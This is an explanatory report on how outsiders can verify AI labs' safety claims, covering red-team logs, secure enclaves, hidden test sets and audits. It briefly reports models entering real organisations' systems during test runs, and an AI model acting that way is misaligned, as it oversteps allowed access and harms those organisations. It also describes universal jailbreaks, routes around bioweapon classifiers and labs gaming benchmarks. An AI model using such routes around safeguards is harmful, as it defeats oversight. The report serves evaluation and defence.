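To find such attempts, she needs records that people kept for some other purpose. For example, the lab's servers may count the requests from each account. If they counted 43,900 requests from the red team's accounts and the log contains 41,200, the lab needs to explain the other 2,700. Computing bills are much less precise and wouldn't show a gap that small.

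Contractors' invoices and saved conversations are especially valuable because the lab doesn't control them. Interviews with the lab's staff may reveal an account the assessor hadn't thought to check. But each kind of record has gaps, and one mistake can affect several records.

### How 133 million exchanges escaped review

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed such a mistake in its *Risk Report* (2026). The following details come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic gives outside contractors access to its models to get their feedback on the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

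A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic could find it later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

An assessor who had sampled the safety logs during those eleven months would have found nothing wrong, because the affected conversations weren't in them. A hash of the logs would also have matched. She could have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges on the feedback platforms with the number in the safety logs.

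After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

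That is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full. It is less reassuring about the red-teaming transcripts, because Anthropic also acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 and none of them were bad, as many as 34 of the rest still could be. The search also depended on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

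Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, while the gap was still open. It now says it didn't consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report, and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes often last so long and affect so many conversations. He adds that if someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

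People checking Anthropic's claims can miss a gap like this if they see only the company's written argument, because they can find weak reasoning in it but can't find conversations its writers didn't know about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. They reviewed a different section, but the limitation would apply to any section.

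According to The Next Web, Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model described the section as largely faithful, but wrote that part of the report was more reassuring than the full record supported and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. A human assessor with the same access would be much more credible, since Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product and was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Even so, Mythos 5 could compare the draft with records that Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have.

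Outsiders have also asked Anthropic how many of its records it has searched. In July, Anthropic reported that it had found three real organisations whose systems its models had entered during 141,006 test runs. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked which dates, models and kinds of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents.

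The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases in Anthropic's later, much larger search took place in tests built by the same outside partner. The July search covered 141,006 runs, about 0.03% of 481 million, although a run and a transcript may not be the same unit. A lab that reports a search result should therefore say which records it searched and what share of the total they were.

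### When the product has changed since the test

An assessor with a complete attack log may still be unable to vouch for the released product. In April 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had addressed the problem. According to OpenAI, its own campaigns with external red teamers had confirmed that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI couldn't properly test that configuration, so it couldn't confirm that the fix had worked.

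OpenAI discussed the same jailbreak in its playbook a month later, as an example of testing that matches a skilled attacker. It wrote that the jailbreak worked across the malicious cyber requests it had given AISI, including in multi-step tasks. It didn't discuss the repair in the playbook.

Publishing AISI's whole log wouldn't have resolved the question, because OpenAI had since changed the system it described. OpenAI's testers might have had a log of the final configuration, but an outsider would still need to confirm that customers got that configuration. Transformer accepts that the new safeguards may have been robust, and that OpenAI also monitored requests and could ban suspicious accounts, but it objects that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

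A good start would be to give every tested configuration an identifier that changes whenever any part of the system does. A name like "GPT-5.5" isn't precise enough, because a lab can replace a filter or change its sensitivity without renaming the model. Instead, the lab could calculate one hash from the model, filters, settings and built-in instructions together. It would publish the tested system's hash in the system card and attach to each answer customers receive the hash of the system that produced it. If the two differed, readers would know that the lab had tested a different system. Labs already have the technology to do this, but a dishonest lab could still attach the tested system's hash to answers from a different one.

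Researchers have also compared systems by their answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to Meta's published Llama models and to companies that sold access to them. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed statistically from those of Meta's originals. AISI could likewise save answers from the configuration it tested, then repeat the prompts after release and compare. To detect a change in the filters, it would need to include prompts that the filters only just allow or block.

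This method works with an ordinary account, but it can miss small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested several such methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and found that comparing text alone was unreliable when a company made subtle changes or swapped the model for only some requests. A difference between two sets of answers also doesn't show whether the new system is easier to break.

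Special hardware could provide stronger proof. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and then use a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement of exactly which program they ran. An assessor could compare that statement with the identifier of the system she had tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that ran standard tests on a Llama 3.1 model this way, without having to reveal the model to the auditor or the test questions to the model's owner.

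The weakness is that the lab or its cloud provider physically controls the chips. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from supposedly secure server processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such keys could forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not the company whose claim is in doubt. Hardware proof can therefore catch honest mistakes, such as a server running last month's filter, but a lab determined to cheat might still get away with it.

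Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a lab show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model or requiring anyone to trust the chip. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could produce such a proof in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The largest commercial models are much bigger. Even at 15 minutes each, proofs for all 41,200 requests in the invented test would take more than a year on one machine. A lab could more realistically prove a few answers that an assessor picked at random.

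Both kinds of proof also have to cover the whole product. If a proof showed only that Fable 5's main model was unchanged, an assessor still wouldn't know whether Anthropic had loosened the classifiers in front of it.

AISI would not have needed any of this technology for GPT-5.5 if it had been able to retest the final configuration. It already had a working jailbreak, and replaying it would have shown whether OpenAI had blocked that exact attack. A few more days spent trying variations would have shown whether the fix also blocked similar attacks. After the release, AISI could have repeated some of the attacks through an ordinary customer account if OpenAI had agreed not to ban the account.

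Outside testers already do some retesting, as SecureBio did when it received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a week before its final report. The main difficulty is finding the time. The lab has to either stop changing its safeguards for several days before a launch or let the testers return soon afterwards and publish what they find. If the lab changes a filter after the retest, someone has to decide whether the change is big enough to test again.

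## Can hidden test sets check a lab without being leaked or gamed?

If AISI had replayed its jailbreak against the final version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have known exactly which attack to expect. A lab with a copy of an attack can train the model to refuse it, or a filter to recognise it, without making the product much harder to break in other ways. It can do the same with published lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, so a good score on a well-known list becomes weaker evidence over time.

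A lab can also spoil a public test by accident when copies of it end up in the lab's training data. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit that runs benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), notes that even companies with rules against training on test questions struggle to keep them out of their data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that they read as strong evidence that test questions leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. A later study they cite found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

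A held-out challenge set consists of prompts that another body writes and keeps secret, so the lab has to prepare for the whole range of harmful requests instead of a known list.

Labs also hold prompts back from their own training, which is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic used a held-out set of 328 prompts for its Claude 2 card. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test built from 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet published. A model is unlikely to have memorised an unpublished result, so such a set guards well against accidental leaks into training data. But the lab's staff can read the questions, rerun the test after every adjustment and stop when they like the score. Kaur therefore wants independent bodies to maintain held-out sets under controlled access.

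Even an outside body's prompts lose some value once it reports its findings, because the lab can then tune the model to those prompts. For example, after OpenAI repaired the weakness SecureBio had reported in GPT-6.2 Astra, new prompts on the same subject would have been a better check than the original ones.

### Building the test

MLCommons runs a test called AILuminate, which has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* The prompts cover 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Each kind has 1,000 hidden prompts, which is enough to catch common failures but not very rare ones.

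MLCommons hired outside suppliers to write the first prompts. It is now opening the work to its own staff, volunteers from member organisations and the public, all of whom must qualify first. Having more writers should make the prompts more varied, but each writer could also leak some. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic and Amazon among the organisations whose people have worked in the group behind AILuminate. Trask and colleagues report that the suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure rules and that the prompts were not "shared broadly" with the group. A simpler rule would bar anyone employed by a tested company from seeing hidden prompts.

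Hidden prompts also become less useful over time, because a prompt that every model passes no longer helps distinguish good models from bad ones. MLCommons is building a system this year to retire prompts that show signs of this, replace them from a reserve, and recheck the balance of topics and difficulty. The statistical methods come from exams like the SAT, whose designers track how hard each question is. Tracking each prompt's difficulty might also expose a leak, for example if one company's models suddenly began passing a prompt that everyone else's still failed. On BenchRisk, a scheme for rating benchmarks, MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median among 26 benchmarks was 5.

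AILuminate's judge is a group of AI models tuned for the task. MLCommons keeps them private and plans to send ambiguous cases to human reviewers. In a draft version of its jailbreak test, MLCommons reports that the judge has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If the second figure means that the judge flags 29.7% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail about three times in ten. MLCommons mostly grades systems against a reference system, which offsets some of the error if the same judge marks both. But the top grade requires a failure rate below 0.1%, which even a perfectly safe system couldn't achieve with such a judge unless MLCommons corrected for the judge's mistakes.

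The body that keeps the prompts also has to decide how often a lab may take the test. MINT Research, which publishes summaries of AI research, notes that Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Suppose 27 variants, each with a true failure rate of 2%, take a test of 1,000 prompts. A typical variant fails 20 prompts, but the luckiest will probably fail only about 12. A lab that published only that result could report a failure rate 40% below the true one.

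Limiting labs to one official run per release would prevent this, and so would publishing the number of runs. MLCommons' FAQ sets no limit on official runs. MLCommons also offers an online practice test with the same private judge as the official test, and labs can use the results internally. A lab that practised often enough might learn which evasive answers the judge accepts, and its score on the hidden test would then rise too.

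MLCommons publishes an overall grade and one for each kind of harm. Labs don't get a log of the hidden items, which protects the prompts but means labs can't contest particular verdicts. In the draft jailbreak test, MLCommons also removed the systems' names. Of 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack than without it, and none received a security grade above "Good". These results are useful evidence about the industry, but without names they can't help a hospital choose a chatbot. Publishing names, dates, exact counts and the number of runs would help the hospital without exposing any prompts.

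Governments can keep hidden sets as well. CEPA says that the United States has had a classified benchmark since June and that other governments don't want to depend on classified American assessments. MLCommons argues that a tester should publish its methods even when the prompts have to stay private. Outsiders can then at least criticise the design.

A hidden set should also include harmless requests. AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that refused everything would do very well. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, including benign ones, that SecureBio now runs regularly on released models. In early November, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. Launch-day results can evidently go out of date within months, which is a reason to repeat the test. However,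 each repeat gives the lab another chance to see the prompts.

### What a gap between public and hidden scores reveals

AILuminate's public and hidden sets contain different prompts, but MLCommons has balanced them so that a system should score similarly on both. A large difference is therefore a warning that the lab has tuned its model to the public set. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts from each set.

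| Model | Failures on public prompts | Failures on hidden prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 60 | 58 |
| This year's | 10 | 45 |

On the public prompts, failures fell by 83%, a figure the lab might well put in its system card. On the hidden prompts, they fell by only 22%, from 58 to 45, and that drop could be partly luck. Judging by last year's scores, the two sets were about equally hard, so difficulty doesn't explain the new gap of 35 failures between them. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one test in 100,000.

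The gap doesn't show whether the lab trained on the public prompts deliberately. It can also understate the tuning, because a model trained on 1,000 public prompts will probably improve somewhat on hidden prompts in the same style. This is a concern for AILuminate, which draws both sets from one pool. Kaur recommends reporting the difference between known and novel families of attack. To measure that, the tester would have to keep some whole techniques, such as role-play or requests in code, out of the public set, not just particular wordings.

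MLCommons asks labs to contact it if their official grade differs a lot from their practice grade. Publishing both grades would let outsiders see the difference.

### Two secrets in one machine

An evaluator usually tests a commercial model by sending prompts to the lab's servers, where the lab could read them. She could avoid this by running the model herself, but the lab would have to give her its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which are very expensive to produce. Trask and colleagues know of no lab that has handed over a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

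Labs have generally dealt with the risk of hidden test prompts leaking by promising in contracts not to record them. Keeping those promises depends on every setting being right, and a mistake like the one that switched off some of Anthropic's safety logging could just as easily leave logging on.

A secure enclave, the same kind of sealed processor area that can prove which model ran, offers a way round the problem. It encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. The millionaires agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running exactly that program, and enter their figures. The enclave outputs who is richer, deletes the figures and shuts down.

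For a model test, the procedure has a few more steps:

1. The lab and the evaluator agree on the test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave.
2. Each side asks the chip for a signed hash of the software it is running and checks that the software is what they agreed on.
3. The lab uploads its model and the evaluator uploads her prompts, both through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
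5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

Reviewing the code is difficult because it may also contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code. The hidden parts may use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code she can't fully read, knowing that it can't leak her prompts.

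Cryptography can also let two parties compute a joint result without a secure enclave. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes SecureDNA, which compares customers' DNA orders with a database of dangerous sequences without revealing either to the other party. Matching sequences is much simpler than running a large language model, so for now enclaves are more practical for testing these models.

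### The trials so far

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran the first trial with AISI and Anthropic. It was a rehearsal to see whether AISI could test an Anthropic model on confidential biosecurity questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought the technique needed to become much more efficient before it could work for leading models.

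In August, Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which each side kept real secrets from the other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and that the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, ran one test using AILuminate prompts from the reserve, which no model had ever processed. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't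 see the model's responses either.

According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, then gave Google a confidential report. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but nobody published a safety score, so customers learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

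The technical report puts the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. The report gives no total cost and says the main burden was legal agreements and code review. Two organisations that have already agreed on contracts and software could reuse them for the next model, which should reduce some of that work.

### What AVERI still had to trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the chip maker and the cloud company don't collude against them. In this trial the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google's own service checked the chip's signed statement, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google also had physical control of the machine, which the TEE.fail attack on such processors requires.

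The code review was also incomplete. The partners decided that rewriting Gemini to run only on publicly available software would take too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would stay closed to inspection.

These gaps mean that the trial protected the prompts better against an accidental leak than against a determined one, but they don't suggest that Google looked at the prompts. The technical report, half of whose 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, openly describes the gaps. Renting the enclave from a company with no stake in the result would improve protection. The 2024 rehearsal, for example, ran on Microsoft's cloud.

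The largest models would also need many processors working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about a model, even if the messages were encrypted. The Gemini test needed only one graphics processor, so this problem didn't arise.

It's also unclear whether the test covered Google's whole product. The technical report describes loading the model's weights and the software that runs it into the enclave, but doesn't mention separate filters, which would have to be there too for the test to cover the whole product.

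### Leaks, recognised testers and attackers who adapt

Without an enclave, the safest policy is to use each prompt once, but that quickly gets expensive. If ten labs each released a model every ten weeks, and each test used 500 prompts, the tester would need about 25,000 new prompts a year. That is roughly as many as AILuminate has in English, including the public ones. Single use is realistic for a narrow subject such as nerve agents, but a broad test needs either an enclave or some tolerance for leaks. A tester that reuses prompts could add a few new ones each time and compare the model's scores on the old and new prompts. A much better score on the old ones would suggest that they had leaked.

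A lab may also recognise the tester. Thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account would set off the lab's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges approved channels with the companies it tests. Those companies then know which traffic is the test, and a dishonest one could send it to a more cautious version of the model. An enclave doesn't solve this, because the lab still knows it is supplying a model for testing. The tester could check for this by sending a small random sample of the prompts through ordinary accounts under other names, then retiring those prompts. If the public product failed far more often than the official results implied, the lab would have to explain the difference. The tester would need the lab's consent in advance to open such accounts, but wouldn't have to identify them.

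The most serious limitation is that a fixed set of prompts doesn't adapt when the model refuses. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had withstood fixed attacks, and keeping those attacks secret would not have made them a harder test. AILuminate's prompts are single messages that MLCommons describes as "unsophisticated and moderately deceptive provocations". A good grade therefore supports a claim that the system usually refuses ordinary harmful requests, but is very weak evidence for a claim that experts found no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours.

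Testers can partly make up for this with attacks that do adapt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. In principle, an evaluator could also load an attack program into an enclave, since the design lets her bring her own code. The program could send thousands of prompts, adjust after each refusal, and report only how many goals it met and how many tries it needed. The lab would learn that its safeguards had failed, but not how. Before the lab could fix them, the evaluator would have to reveal some of the successful attacks, and she would then need to write new ones for the next test.

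## Do security audits and attestations show that confidential checks can be trusted?

When an evaluator tests a model in secret and publishes only a count, everyone else has to decide whether to trust the result she signed. Businesses often make similar decisions. A hospital that stores its records with a cloud company, for example, asks for an independent examiner's attestation and relies on it instead of inspecting the company's servers. People who want confidential checks for AI usually have in mind one of four arrangements from computer security.

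| Arrangement | Who examines | Standard | What the examiners see | What outsiders receive | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A licensed accounting firm | US accountants' criteria for security and up to four other topics | Policies, records, interviews, samples of daily work | Customers get the report in confidence; the public may get a short version | The company for its description, the firm for its opinion |
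| Penetration-test letter | A security firm | Whatever the contract names | The system itself, within agreed limits | A page or two on request | Mostly the client; contracts usually cap the testers' liability |
| Common Criteria certificate | A licensed laboratory, under a certification body | An international standard, plus the vendor's own list of claims | The product, its design documents and sometimes its source code | The certificate, a report and the list of claims | The vendor; certificates commonly disclaim any warranty |
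| Bank test under DORA | Attackers the bank hires, under a public authority | An EU regulation and its technical rules | The bank's live systems | Usually nothing | The bank; outside testers must carry insurance |

In all four, the company under examination pays for the work and usually picks who does it.

### SOC 2 and the difference between a rule and a habit

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, which software companies show to business customers. The company describes its system and states that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A control is any routine that reduces a risk, such as cancelling a worker's password on their last day. Accountants then examine the statement and give an opinion on it.

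A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The accountants might read the rule about passwords on 1 March and conclude that it would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, they also check whether people followed it over a set period, usually three to twelve months. They might pick 25 workers who left, look up when each password stopped working, and report that two still worked for a week after the worker left.

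Anthropic's missing bioweapons filters show why this matters. Anthropic had classifiers and logging for dangerous conversations, but for eleven months they weren't running on contractors' traffic. An accountant who examined their design on one day could have approved both. An accountant who tested them in use over those months would have had a fair chance of noticing the gap, but only if Anthropic had included the contractors' platforms in its description of the system.

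Suppose a lab wanted a SOC 2 opinion to support the claim of 2,000 red-team hours without a universal jailbreak. A Type 1 opinion might read: "On 1 August, the lab had suitable procedures for recording red-team hours, attempts and verdicts." A Type 2 opinion might add: "From 1 August to 31 October, staff followed them." Neither opinion would cover whether anyone found a jailbreak. A lab could get the same opinion even if every attack on its model succeeded, as long as it recorded the results properly. The opinion would still help an assessor calculating a success rate from the log.

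The AICPA's broader rules also let accountants examine a single measurable statement, as they do for some companies' greenhouse gas emissions. An accounting firm could vouch for the 2,000 hours this way, though it would need specialists to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues note that some leading labs already have SOC 2 reports, but these cover conventional security, such as who can access customers' data. The SOC 2 criteria mention penetration tests only as one way a company might check itself, so a lab's report isn't evidence about jailbreaks.

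### The penetration tester's letter

Penetration testers do attack the system. They look for unexpected failures, chain small weaknesses together and try to reach a goal such as stealing data. The client gets a full report that explains each way in and how to close it. The client's customers, if they ask, usually get a summary letter with the dates, the scope and sometimes the number of flaws. Published guides explain how to run a test, but no general rule specifies what the letter must contain.

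A firm's letter about the 2,000 hours of testing might read: "Between 3 and 28 August, we attacked the release version for 2,000 hours under rules agreed with the lab. We found no universal jailbreak. We give no assurance about later versions." Labs already publish similar statements, but here the outside firm signs it, which is useful because the testers know what they did. However, the lab may have ruled out the most promising attacks, or hired two firms and shown customers only the more favorable letter.

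### Common Criteria and attacks of a stated strength

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects, against which threats and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory studies the design and then attacks the product. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

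The evaluators score each possible attack by adding up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. Under the general method, an attack that takes up to a day gets 0 points for time, one that takes up to three months gets 10, and one that takes more than six months gets 19. Needing an expert adds 6. A total of 9 or less counts as "basic", 10 to 13 as "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 as "moderate" and 20 to 24 as "high". A product passes at a given strength if they find no workable attack at that strength or below.

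On this scale, AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was a basic attack. It took experts six hours, which scores 6 points if they used ordinary equipment and public information. If they used restricted information from OpenAI, the score would rise by 3 to 9, which is still in the bottom band. A laboratory that found the same jailbreak would have had to fail that version at every strength.

A certificate for the 2,000-hour claim might read: "The laboratory found no universal jailbreak of this version, in this configuration, that an attacker of moderate strength could carry out." This is much more informative than a number of hours because it describes the attacker. An expert who needs three months, using public information and ordinary tools, scores 16, which counts as moderate. Of the four arrangements, this one comes closest to certifying that a system resisted attack.

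Chip security certification would be the hardest to copy for language models. A chip laboratory can study the design and estimate how long an outsider would need for an attack, so it doesn't have to spend three months on every one. Nobody can read a language model's weights like a circuit diagram, so an evaluator's estimate for a jailbreak would be closer to a guess. Evaluations also commonly take months, and by then the AI lab may have replaced the version that the certificate covers.

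Laboratories miss security flaws even in chips. In 2024 NinjaLab, a French security company, extracted secret keys from Infineon security chips, including those in some YubiKey login devices. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The attack requires physical possession of the device and about €11,000 of equipment, so the risk to most owners is small. Still, the case gives reason to doubt that a licensed laboratory would find every flaw in a chatbot.

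The vendor's list of claims can also be very modest. Microsoft's 2002 certificate for Windows 2000 relied on a security profile written for "non-hostile" users who might make casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate and the profile made its limits clear, but a buyer who saw only the certificate could easily have assumed that it covered attacks by criminals. An AI lab could similarly get a certificate for resisting attacks made in a single English message.

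### How the EU tests its banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the more important banks and other financial firms, selected by authorities, to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. An outside intelligence firm first works out who might realistically attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, without most of its staff knowing. If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a working password, so they can test what lies behind the first barrier. Labs do something similar when they let AISI switch off a filter.

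The largest banks must use outside testers every time. Other firms may use their own staff but must bring in outsiders at least every third time. The authority approves the scope of the test and afterwards receives a summary of the findings and the bank's plan for fixing the problems. The authority then gives the bank an attestation that the test met the requirements, so authorities in other EU countries can accept the test without ordering another.

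The findings stay secret, and the attestation doesn't show how well the bank did. A bank whose testers reached the payment system gets the same document as one whose testers made no progress. An AI version might read, "The authority confirms that the lab's red-team test met the rules." The lab in the invented example couldn't get this attestation because its test lasted less than four weeks.

Customers can't learn from a sentence like that whether the safeguards held. But the authority knows, and it can keep pressing for repairs after the test ends. Copying DORA for AI would therefore require an authority with enough expert staff to follow a test and enough power to act on a bad result. If the authority lacked either, the public would have confirmation that the test was done properly but no reason to think that anyone had used the findings.

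### When the signature meant little

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues describe how the consulting meant Andersen was auditing work it had helped design. They also cite Wirecard, a German payments company, as an example of how pressure to keep a large client can distort an auditor's incentives.

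After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. In 39% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2024, the audit firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An unsupported opinion can also be correct.

Some examiners hardly check at all. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million.

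SOC 2 reports have come under similar suspicion. TechCrunch reported in March 2026 that an anonymous critic had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for its customers and relying on auditors who rubber-stamped the reports. Delve denied this and said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. If Delve is right, the value of each report depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked, which customers can't easily tell from the report.

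Letting a company's own staff do the checking has also gone badly. Brundage and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. AI lab employees are in a comparable position when they are asked to rule on borderline transcripts just before a launch.

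Attestations can still have value, since scandals are weak evidence about the thousands of reports that nobody has challenged. But the SEC could demand BF Borgers' files, and PCAOB inspectors can demand files from other firms that audit listed companies. No comparable body inspects AI assessors. If an assessor copied last year's paperwork, the public would probably find out only if an employee spoke up.

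Brundage and colleagues add that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Auditors promise "reasonable assurance", while much of the public thinks they guarantee there is no fraud. An AI assessor who confirms a lab's 2,000 hours should therefore say whether she looked for forged records or assumed the lab's records were genuine.

### A few hundred people and a deadline

In early December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before having those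 standards to check against.

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Accountants who do SOC 2 audits and laboratories that do Common Criteria evaluations at least know what they have to examine.

Assessors are also scarce. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably a few hundred full-time employees worldwide specialise in this work. They put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. On those figures, the six people in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would be about a third of Apollo's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs experts to match every role in the development team. Demand may soon grow, because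 California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Large accounting and security firms could supply more auditors. Product-testing laboratories multiplied once manufacturers needed them, and Brundage and colleagues expect that demand could increase the number of AI auditing firms in the same way. If the field grows quickly, though, some new firms might sell cheap approvals without checking carefully.

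### The dispute over independence

Most AI assessors get their money from philanthropists, the labs or both. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, although OpenAI provided free use of its model for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Defenders answer that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to judge the labs' models.

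The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman also objects to the philanthropic money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that set up the evaluators, and he asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry. He criticizes the structure but doesn't cite a case of a donor softening a report. He applies a fair test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the ties would trust the assessment materially less.

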